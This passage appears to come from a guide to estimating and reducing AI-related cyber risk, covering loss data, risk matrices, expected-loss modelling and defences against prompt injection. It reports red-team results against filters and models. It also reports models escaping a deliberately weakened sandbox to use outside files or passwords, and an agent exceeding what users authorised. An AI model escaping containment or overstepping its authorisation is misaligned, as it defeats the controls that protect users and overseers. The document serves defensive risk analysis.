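| Resilience | Mid-size to large companies, average revenue $2.04 billion | First half of 2026 | About $470,000 |
| Chubb | US companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | 2025 | About $4.4 million, up from $2.2 million |
| NetDiligence | Large companies (115 claims) | 2020 to 2024 | $11.9 million, but $4.9 million for 2024 alone |

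Some figures in this table suggest that cyber losses are falling, and others suggest that they have doubled. Both can be true because trends can differ by company size. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) found that the average loss rose sharply for large companies but stayed stable for small and medium-sized ones. It attributes the increase partly to downtime and to lawsuits over data breaches and privacy.

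Survey figures can also be mislabelled as claims data. Risk & Insurance's *US Cyber Breach Costs Hit Record $10.2 Million* (2026) attributes average breach costs of $10.2 million in the United States and $4.4 million worldwide to Chubb's report. Those figures match IBM's 2025 survey averages, so Chubb was probably quoting IBM. Chubb's own average claim from large US companies was coincidentally also about $4.4 million, which adds to the confusion.

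Multiplying Coalition's claims rate of 1.54% by $116,000 gives a rough expected annual loss of about $1,800 per policyholder for all types of cyber incident combined. The figure covers only insured losses, and an individual company's risk could be much higher. It is still a useful check on any estimate that puts a single AI threat at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

The insurer Resilience recorded no losses from prompt injection, attacks on models or misuse of agents in the first half of 2026, which is the most direct insurance evidence on AI. This is hard to reconcile with the 21% in IBM's survey, though the two cover different companies and mostly different months. IBM's interviewees could also count an incident that started with a badly configured cloud account as an AI breach, while an insurer would classify it differently.

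Resilience's zero is provisional, because recent claims take time to develop and the company expects its half-year figures to rise. Resilience also doesn't publish the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate how high the true rate might be. The zero is also weak evidence about ordinary flaws in AI servers. Resilience describes a ransomware attack, run by an AI agent, that began with the 2025 missing login check in Langflow. The agent moved on to a database and a configuration server, where it encrypted 1,342 items with a key that nobody can recover. A claims database would probably record that attack as ransomware, without showing that an AI product was the way in. Verizon's incident types don't include AI.

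A few large events also distort the shares of losses that insurers report. Resilience traces 85.3% of losses in the first half of 2026 to deceived employees, up from 17.7% two years earlier, and argues that AI has made such deception more convincing. But incidents at suppliers caused 81.5% of its losses in the first half of 2024 and only 2.3% two years later, when no supplier incident was as costly. The share due to deception would therefore have risen sharply even if criminals had deceived no more people than before. Extortion, a category that overlaps with deception, accounted for 5.8% of claims in 2026 and 73% of losses.

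### The FBI's $893 million

The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first edition to report AI-linked losses separately. PPC Land reports that 22,364 complaints referred to AI and involved losses of more than $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints.

The $893 million measures losses from AI-assisted fraud. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social media profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents among the methods. About 71% of the money, or $632 million, went to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The criminals deceived people without needing to attack an AI system, so a company can't use this figure to justify spending on defences for its models.

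The total is uncertain even as a measure of fraud. The FBI warns that it may be too low, and many victims can't tell that a profile or document came from an AI tool. Some may also blame AI for material a person made. The IC3 separately lists $435 million in losses from data breaches, which are closer to the losses an attack on a company's AI might cause, but it doesn't say how much of that involved AI.

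The FBI figure is better evidence for checking payments. Resilience describes a case in which the finance chief of a small financial firm joined an audio-only meeting and heard AI-generated voices of the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussing an urgent acquisition. The finance chief wired the money as instructed. Resilience recovered all of it through the bank, but a call to the chief executive's usual number would have exposed the fraud before any money moved.

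### Pricing an attack on the support agent

None of these sources gives a dependable cost for an attack on a support agent, so the example company has to estimate each part of the cost itself. Suppose the company caps refunds at $2,000 a day and an attacker obtains them for three days before anyone notices. The attacker can take at most $6,000. An investigation at Verizon's median cost adds $25,000, and extra staff time while the agent is switched off might add $4,000. The total would be $35,000, of which the refund cap limits only the $6,000 in refunds.

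The estimate becomes much less certain if the agent has also sent out customers' records. Median legal costs would add $22,000, for a total of $57,000. But in the worst 2.5% of claims that included legal costs, those costs exceeded $4.1 million, about a tenth of annual revenue for a company that takes in $40 million a year.

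## How should likelihood be weighed against impact?

The example company now has rough cost estimates for some attacks. To rank those attacks, it must combine each cost with a likelihood. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, which is quick but can put threats in the wrong order. Multiplying an estimated frequency by an estimated cost gives a better ranking, but the company has to check how much that ranking depends on its guesses. It also needs a separate rule for losses it couldn't survive.

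### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

In a typical risk matrix, a team rates each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies the ratings, and starts with the highest-scoring threats. This approach is common in software security. According to *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018), OWASP's guide to testing software starts from the formula risk = likelihood × impact and recommends numbers for each.

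The risk analyst Tony Cox published the best-known critique of risk matrices in 2008. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. On a matrix from a US military standard, both would arguably count as frequent. The first is rated a medium risk because each spill does negligible harm, while the second is rated high. But the first leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

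The matrix fails here because each rating covers a wide range of values and doesn't show where in that range a threat falls. Multiplying the ratings adds another error. As Krisper points out, nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", and replacing them with numbers doesn't make the multiplication meaningful.

The example company could make the same mistake. Suppose each step on its scales covers a factor of ten, so that a likelihood of 2 means 0.01 to 0.1 events a year and an impact of 3 means $100,000 to $1 million. The company expects a serious prompt injection of its support agent 0.05 times a year, costing $1.5 million each time, which scores 2 × 4 = 8. It expects staff to leak data through AI tools 0.3 times a year, costing $200,000 each time, which scores 3 × 3 = 9. The leaks rank higher even though their expected annual loss is $60,000, compared with $75,000 for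 the injection.

The company should add the ratings on scales like these, because each step up multiplies the frequency or the cost by ten. Multiplying the ratings gives disproportionately high scores to threats in the middle of both scales. Two ratings of 3 score 9, while ratings of 1 and 5 score only 5, although both pairs cover the same range of expected losses. Adding gives both of the company's threats a 6, which removes the error but doesn't show which threat is larger. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page, notes that risks within one cell of such a matrix can differ by a factor of 100.

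Better design can't solve this completely. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains that threats with equal expected loss lie along a curve on a graph of likelihood against impact, while the cells of a matrix have straight edges. The curve therefore always cuts through cells, and some threats in a higher-rated cell will have a smaller expected loss than some in a lower-rated one. Cox set out three modest requirements, including that every threat in the top category should have a larger expected loss than every threat in the bottom one. Only one way of colouring a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all the requirements, and the same is true of a four-by-four matrix.

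Cox's most serious objection concerns threats that become less likely as they become more harmful. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the simple matrix Cox used, which has only "low" and "high" on each scale. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and a threat's frequency is always 0.75 minus its severity. A threat with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium because it is high on one scale, but its frequency times its severity is only 0.065. A threat at 0.375 on both scales is rated low, but its product is 0.14. In this example, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so a team would do better choosing at random than using the matrix.

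### The case for keeping the matrix

People who defend matrices mostly argue that they are quick and easy to explain. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends them for an early, coarse sorting of safety issues, so that specialists can examine the most important ones in detail. It says that non-specialists easily understand a matrix's visual format, but it also lists drawbacks, including that a matrix considers issues one at a time and doesn't show the total risk.

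Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's objection on real data on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, though the largest low risk was 1,000 times the smallest. The researchers could produce a wrong order only by inventing extra data points that fitted the pattern. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them.

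That result is less reassuring for a company with a short list of threats. The infections' frequencies differed by a factor of about a million, so even a coarse tool could distinguish many of them. The example company's five main threats have expected losses between $30,000 and $80,000, which are too close together for a tool whose cells each span a factor of 100 to rank.

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) used two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public to test the claim that matrices are easy to understand. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 7.6 of 18 questions comparing risks, and people who read a short paragraph of text answered 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4 when the researchers changed the labels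 from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 to show that each level was five times the one before. A company that wants to keep its matrix could therefore improve it simply by putting real frequencies and amounts on the axes.

Another defence of risk matrices is that organisations have no numbers to use instead. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble with Risk Matrices*, replies that a rating is also a subjective judgement, with the usual weaknesses. Wall's argument is stronger, because a person who rates a threat 3 for likelihood has already guessed how often it will happen. Writing that guess as "once in five years" lets a colleague disagree with it.

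Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors could rate the same hazard in public leisure activities very differently, even after long reflection. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the layout of the matrix may favour estimates that keep managers from noticing an issue. A team can also lower a score by splitting one threat into several. If the company listed four ways of taking over its workflow server, with each expected 0.05 times a year, each would score 6 on the multiplied scale, while the combined threat would score 9. Splitting the threat wouldn't change the total expected loss.

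### Expected annual loss at the example company

The next table multiplies frequency by cost for the company's five main threats. All figures are invented to show the method. The $1.5 million is the cost of an injection that exposes many customers' records, which is much worse than the $35,000 refund fraud priced earlier.

| Threat | Events per year | Cost of one event | Expected annual loss | Place by frequency | Place by severity |
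|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the workflow server | 0.20 | $400,000 | $80,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Injection of the support agent | 0.05 | $1,500,000 | $75,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Data leaked through staff use of AI | 0.30 | $200,000 | $60,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Poisoned package or model | 0.02 | $2,000,000 | $40,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Stolen model keys | 0.50 | $60,000 | $30,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | | $285,000 | | |

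Ranking the threats by frequency gives the exact reverse of ranking them by severity, which is the pattern that worried Cox. Frequency alone would put stolen keys first, although they have the smallest expected loss, and severity alone would put poisoning first, although it ranks fourth by expected loss. The server takeover is third on both lists but has the largest expected loss because it is moderately likely and moderately expensive.

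A small change in the estimates would reverse the order of the top two threats. Injection would rank above the server takeover if the company expected it 0.054 times a year instead of 0.05. Nobody can estimate the frequency of such an attack that precisely, so the company should treat the two as tied. It can be more confident that both matter more than stolen keys, since the expected frequency of injection would have to fall to 0.02 a year for injection and stolen keys to tie.

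The $285,000 total is high for a real company of this size. The insurer Coalition's figures work out to roughly $1,800 a year in insured losses per policyholder, so the total is almost 160 times that. Many policyholders are probably smaller and run no AI agents, and insurance doesn't cover every loss, but those differences might not explain such a large gap. A real company that reached a total like this should recheck its frequencies and costs before basing a budget request on it.

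### Estimating a frequency from two quiet years

The company has run its support agent for two years without a known injection, but two years is too short to show how rare injections are. The company can start with an estimate from outside evidence and adjust it using its own experience.

Statisticians often describe such a starting belief, or prior, with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters. The shape works like a number of incidents already seen, and the rate works like the number of years it took to see them. The average frequency is the shape divided by the rate. To update the prior, the company adds its own incidents to the shape and its own years to the rate:

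new average = (shape + incidents) ÷ (rate + years)

The figure of 0.05 comes from a prior with a shape of 0.2 and a rate of 2, which averages 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 injections a year. After two years with no incidents, the average falls to (0.2 + 0) ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.05.

The true frequency could be far from this average. Under the updated distribution, there is a 50% chance that it is below about once in 190 years and a 5% chance that it is above about once in four years. The small chance of a high frequency accounts for most of the average.

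The choice of prior also matters more than the two years of data, as the next table shows.

| Prior (shape, rate) | Average before | Average after two quiet years | Expected annual loss | Place among the five threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.009 | About $14,000 | 5 |
| 0.2, 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | $75,000 | 2 |
| 1, 10 | 0.10 | 0.083 | $125,000 | 1 |
| 0.2, 20 | 0.01 | 0.009 | About $14,000 | 5 |
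| 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $375,000 | 1 |

The priors in the first three rows have the same average and differ only in how firmly the company holds it. After two years without an incident, the estimated frequency barely changes if the prior is worth ten years of evidence, but falls sharply if it is worth about ten weeks. The expected loss therefore varies ninefold between people who would all have said "once in ten years" at the start.

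If the company would notice only one injection in five, the two quiet years count as 0.4 years of evidence, and the average becomes 0.2 ÷ 2.4, or 0.083. The expected loss rises to $125,000 even though no attack has taken place.

One injection in the third year would raise the estimated average to 1.2 ÷ 5 = 0.24 a year, almost five times the previous figure. The company should therefore write down its prior and the reasons for it, so that after an incident it can update the figure instead of arguing about it from scratch.

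### Using ranges instead of single figures

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely known method for estimating risk and showing how uncertain the estimates are. The *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* from The Open Group, an industry consortium, defines risk as the probable frequency and magnitude of future loss. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* explains how to estimate both.

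An analyst begins by describing one specific loss, including who attacks, what they attack and what the company loses. At the example company, refund fraud and the theft of customers' records should be separate cases, even if both start with an injected email, because their costs are very different.

The analyst then estimates how often the loss will happen. If the company has good records, the analyst uses them directly. If not, the analyst can split the frequency into the number of attempts a year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. FAIR calls this chance "vulnerability", which is confusing because most security teams use the word for a flaw in a product.

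A small frequency can be easier to judge when it is split into how often an attacker tries and how likely the attacker is to succeed. For example, the attacker described earlier, who sends the support agent 200 different emails, has about an 87% chance of success. A frequency of 0.05 successful attacks a year therefore means that such an attacker comes along about once in 17 years. Support staff who have read the inbox for two years may have a view on whether that is plausible, even if they couldn't judge the 0.05 directly.

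For each quantity, the analyst gives a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. The Open Group recommends starting with an absurdly wide range and narrowing it. To test the range, the analyst imagines choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000, one if the true value falls within the range and the other if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

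The cost has its own range, and some parts of it may not arise. For example, the company will always have to investigate an injection, but customers may not sue. FAIR therefore gives later losses, such as those from lawsuits, their own probability.

### Simulating a year

The Monte Carlo method combines the ranges by simulation. For each simulated year, a computer draws a random number of events for each threat and a random cost for each event, then adds up the costs. After thousands of simulated years, the analyst can see how often the total exceeded any given amount.

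In a simple version of the company's case, we can calculate the chances without a simulation. For the next table, we assume that events happen at random, the five threats are independent, and every event costs exactly the amount given earlier.

| Total loss in one year | Chance |
|---|---|
| More than zero | 66% |
| More than $250,000 | 33% |
| More than $500,000 | 14% |
| More than $1 million | 7% |
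| More than $3 million | 0.2% |

The company would lose nothing in about one year in three and more than $1 million in about one year in 14. The average loss of $285,000 doesn't show either of these. Managers may also find a 7% chance of losing more than $1 million easier to discuss than an average that probably won't match any actual year's loss.

Assigning each threat a single cost understates the chance of a very expensive year. Suppose the analyst replaces the $1.5 million cost of an injection with a 90% range of $150,000 to $5 million, using a skewed (log-normal) distribution, which is common for losses. The average stays at about $1.5 million and half of injections cost less than about $870,000, but 12% cost more than $3 million. Injection alone then gives the company a 0.6% chance each year of an event costing more than $3 million, three times the chance in the table for all five threats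 together.

Assuming independence also makes very bad years look rarer than they are. An attacker who takes over the workflow server can steal the model keys stored there, so two of the company's threats can happen together. The Open Group treats the factors in its model as independent, which keeps the calculation simple but fits connected AI systems poorly. An analyst can partly correct this by adding the cost of stolen keys to some of the simulated server takeovers.

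The Open Group itself warns that a simulation can't be more precise than the estimates that go into it. The frequencies of 0.05 and 0.02 have only one significant digit, so the company should report its total as about $300,000 a year. The exercise is worthwhile if it changes a decision. If every plausible set of ranges puts the same two threats at the top, the company can stop refining its estimates and start work on defences. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, similarly argues that time spent debating whether a probability in a matrix is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping out how accidents could happen and checking that the safeguards work.

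Lebo, a member of the FAIR Institute, applies the method to generative AI in *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*. The playbook separates five kinds of risk: staff using AI without approval, the company building a model, the company hosting one, the company renting one from a provider, and attackers using AI. These categories help a company list cases, but the company still has to find the frequencies and costs itself.

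### How accurate are expert estimates?

All these methods rely on people's guesses where data are missing, and there is little evidence about how accurate such guesses are for cyber risk. Recent studies mostly measure whether experts agree, not whether they are right.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a number one-third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, although the experts generally estimated that more capable AI would help attackers more.

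Part of the difference may be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a cost has no upper limit. But the finding still matters for the example company, since its cost figures and its estimates of the number of attackers are both quantities. It should expect people to disagree more about whether an injection would cost $150,000 or $5 million than about whether a given email would fool the agent.

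In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups of experts looked at the same results from AI hacking tests and estimated how likely AI was to help someone develop malware. One group was clearly more cautious, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Their discussion showed that experts probably disagreed partly because they were making slightly different assumptions about the scenario. That supports FAIR's advice to describe the loss precisely before estimating anything.

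Organisations can also give more weight to people who estimate well. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes a method developed by Roger Cooke, in which experts first answer test questions with known answers, such as how many new types of ransomware appeared in the past year. Each expert gives a middle estimate and a range. When the analyst combines the experts' estimates for the real questions, those who did better on the test get more weight. But skill at answering general questions may not carry over to forecasting attacks on one company's support agent.

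The example company can run its own test by writing down 90% ranges for things it will soon know, such as the number of suspicious emails next month or the hours needed to patch the gateway. About 18 of every 20 ranges should contain the true value. A well-calibrated estimator would get 15 or fewer out of 20 right only about 4% of the time, so a score that low would suggest overconfidence. The test can't check estimates of rare disasters, which are the ones the company most needs to get right.

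### Losses that an average can't handle

Expected annual loss treats a certain loss of $30,000 and a 1% chance of losing $3 million as equally bad, even for a company that $3 million would bankrupt. Such a company has a good reason to deal with injection before the server takeover, even though the takeover has a slightly higher expected loss. With the range of costs above, the company has about a 6% chance over ten years of at least one injection that costs more than $3 million.

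Much of the harm to outsiders may never appear in the company's accounts. The Open Group counts harm to customers only when they react in a way that costs the company money, for instance by suing. Suppose an agent leaks the records of 20,000 customers, each of whom loses $100 in time and money. The harm to them is $2 million, but if the resulting lawsuits cost the company $200,000, its risk analysis will include only the $200,000. The company could calculate the harm to customers separately and show both figures to whoever makes the decision.

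Some threats also lack a usable record of past frequency. The figure of 0.02 a year for a poisoned package or model combines malicious packages, which have affected many companies, with poisoned models, which hardly appear in the record. For poisoned models alone, one expert might estimate 0.0001 a year and another 0.1. At $2 million per event, the expected annual loss could be anywhere from $200 to $200,000, so the threat could rank last or first. In that case, the company can't use expected loss to rank the threat and needs to decide on other grounds.

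One option is for the company to decide how large a loss it will tolerate at several levels of probability, which Krisper calls a "risk appetite". For example, its directors might accept a 10% yearly chance of losing more than $500,000, but only a 0.1% chance of losing more than $3 million. The company's current chances are 14% and at least 0.2%, so it exceeds both limits. The directors then have to pay for more protection or admit they will accept more risk than they said.

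The company can also buy insurance. An insurer has to charge more than it expects to pay out, so the company would lose money on average by insuring small losses it could easily bear. Insurance makes more sense for rare losses that could bankrupt the company. But the policy has a limit and may exclude some attacks, and a payment to the company doesn't recover customers' stolen records.

When the company can't estimate how often a threat occurs, it can still require minimum safeguards, however unlikely an attack seems. CISA's patching rules similarly give agencies three days to fix the most dangerous exposed flaws, even if nobody has exploited them. The best minimum safeguards are cheap and limit the damage from many different attacks, as a daily cap on refunds does, so the company doesn't need to know which attack is coming.

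Critics object that worst cases can justify any amount of spending. Someone could claim that an attack has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a billion-dollar loss. Its expected annual loss would be $100,000, more than that of any threat in the company's table. Raising the imagined loss to $10 billion would raise the expected loss to $1 million, and no evidence could show whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. The Open Group requires analysts who use a worst-case cost to pair it with the frequency of the worst case, which is usually much lower than that of a typical attack. This rule doesn't help if nobody knows how often the worst case happens.

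A company's own losses can't exceed its value. If the example company is worth $20 million, its owners can't lose a billion dollars, and a one in 10,000 yearly chance of losing everything costs them an average of $2,000 a year. Cutting the yearly chance of bankruptcy from 0.6% to 0.3% would save them an average of $60,000 a year (0.003 × $20 million). They might sensibly pay somewhat more than that to avoid ruin, but not millions.

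This limit doesn't apply to harm to other people. The example company can still estimate an upper bound on that harm from the records it holds and the payments its agent can make, and it can lower that bound by deleting old records. A leading AI developer would find this much harder, because thieves could use a stolen model in ways that harm people who have never dealt with the developer.

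## How much risk does each defence remove?

After ranking its threats by expected loss, the example company needs to estimate how much of that loss each defence would remove. Suppose the best affordable defence against a takeover of the workflow server, its largest threat, removes 10% of the $80,000 expected annual loss, while a spending cap removes 90% of the $30,000 expected annual loss from stolen model keys, its smallest threat. The server defence would cut the company's expected loss by $8,000 a year, and the cap would cut it by $27,000. If the two defences cost the same, the company should buy the cap first.

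A defence can make attacks succeed less often or reduce the damage from each successful attack. Its drawbacks include the engineers' time it takes and anything the AI system can no longer do.

### Filters and trained resistance

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks what an agent reads or does and flags or blocks anything that looks malicious. Model makers also train models to ignore injected instructions by using examples of attacks.

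*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Meta-SecAlign, a version of the Llama model trained to resist injection, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time. In a competition, more than 500 people together broke every defence they attacked.

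These results show what skilled attackers with plenty of computing power can do, which is more than most criminals will attempt. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most injections researchers have found on the web are unsophisticated.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, measures what filters add to a newer model. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, professional testers made ten attempts at each scenario.

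| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no filters | Successful attempts, with filters | Scenarios broken, no filters | Scenarios broken, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

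In both coding tests, the filters cut the attack success rate by about 78%. But the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, so the filters gave little protection against an attacker who kept trying. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker usually can't practise on the target, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

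The same effect would occur at the example company, where 200 different emails, each with a 1% chance of success, give an attacker an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. A filter that cuts each email's chance by 78% lowers the attacker's overall chance to 36%, a reduction of less than 60%. If each email started with a 5% chance, the filter would lower the overall chance only from nearly 100% to 89%.

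One safeguard can also weaken another. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, a safeguard passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The requests that triggered the safeguard may also have contained better attacks, so the switch to an older model may not explain the whole difference.

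A company that rents its models can choose one that resists injection well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models in a public competition. Gray Swan's results from December 2026, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, show a much wider range. Given up to 15 tries, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which companies can host themselves, 94.3% of the time. Switching models may therefore reduce risk more than adding a filter, although a company that moves from a self-hosted model to a rented one has to send its data to a provider.

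A defence that works well on one task may work less well on another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its optimism on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on. In Anthropic's later coding test, the stronger attacker succeeded against the same model in 91% of attempts without filters and 18% with them. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has conceded prompt injection may never be fully solved.

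Filters need continual updates because attackers change their methods. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google's staff collect new attacks, generate variations on them and retrain the filters. They then simulate attacks with and without each defence, but Gavish gives no figures for the difference. A firm of 300 people could hardly do this work itself and would depend on its suppliers.

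### Human approval

Many agents ask a person for approval before they take a risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment on manual approval with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences than real users would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

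Independent evidence also suggests that human review can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the user's files. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

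*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even careful reviewers can miss an attack that consists of several harmless-looking steps. For example, a person might let an agent open a customer's file, save a copy to a shared folder, and then email a link to that folder. Each step might be routine, but together they send the file to a stranger.

Anthropic's automatic check refused 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version did worse in real use, missing 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The earlier version also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but the agent could usually find another way to do the task. Anthropic still recommends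 human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test automatic checks against prompt injection. Only 0.09% of attacks on three Claude models succeeded with the check off, and none succeeded with it on, so the test shows little about how much the check helps. The results are more informative for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose own check cut the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

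Asking people for approval less often could make them pay more attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests a design that ties each approval to one exact effect, such as a payment of a stated amount to a named person. The agent completed all 97 harmless tasks in a standard test with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task, but the people approving them were simulated. When the simulated people were assumed to tire and were asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% of sessions ended in a successful attack. Most of these attacks used actions that no longer required approval.

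The example company faces the same choice over refunds. If the agent handles 50 refunds a day and each takes a minute to check, reviewing them all would take 50 minutes of staff time. Reviewing only refunds above $200 might take five minutes, but an attacker could ask for many smaller ones. A daily cap on total refunds would limit the loss from those smaller refunds without more staff review.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

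Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. Security engineers enforce the limit outside the model, for instance in the database, so it still holds when an attacker fools the model. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that limiting an agent to a single record can reduce a breach to "a log entry".

Hayes gives no measured effect, but the example company can estimate one. It expects 0.05 serious injections of its support agent a year, each costing $1.5 million. The cost is that high mainly because the agent can look up every customer. If the company limits the agent to the record of the customer it is answering, and a successful injection then costs $35,000 (the earlier estimate for refund fraud), the expected annual loss falls from $75,000 to $1,750. The filter in the earlier example, which lowers the attacker's overall chance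 of success from 87% to 36%, would reduce the loss to about $31,000.

The estimate depends on the limit working. Anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, so engineers would have to confirm each customer's identity another way, such as with a login. The agent would also be less useful for requests that involve several accounts.

A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can use. It suits coding assistants, because someone who takes over the assistant can damage only what is inside. It can also make an agent more convenient. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. The main drawback is maintenance, since engineers have to configure each new capability. Tasks that need network access also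 weaken the isolation.

Capable models sometimes get out of badly built sandboxes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic deliberately weakened. In most scenarios, escaping was the only way to complete the task. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These figures don't apply to a well-built sandbox, but they are a reason to keep passwords out of reach of a weak one.

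A sandbox wouldn't stop refund fraud at the example company. The agent needs access to the payment system to do its job, so an attacker who controls the agent can use that system too.

### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

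1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps and tools to use.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as emails and extracts the information the program asks for.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it.
4. The interpreter checks these labels against the company's policy before it uses a tool, and blocks any use that breaks the policy.

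Only the model without tools reads an instruction hidden in an email, so the instruction can't add a step to the plan. The labels guard against a subtler attack, in which the attacker leaves the plan unchanged but supplies a false recipient for a confidential file.

Researchers disagree about how much this separation reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted injections, in which CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a share of the tasks comparable to an undefended agent's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL again and found that it blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but its usefulness collapsed, while some attacks succeeded with the checks off. In the same tests, a newer design called RANDORI was almost perfectly secure and as useful as an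 undefended agent. If other teams can reproduce that result, the loss of usefulness may come from CaMeL's particular design rather than from separation itself.

CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because its planning model writes long programs, sometimes has to rewrite them after errors, and needs extra model calls to read untrusted text.

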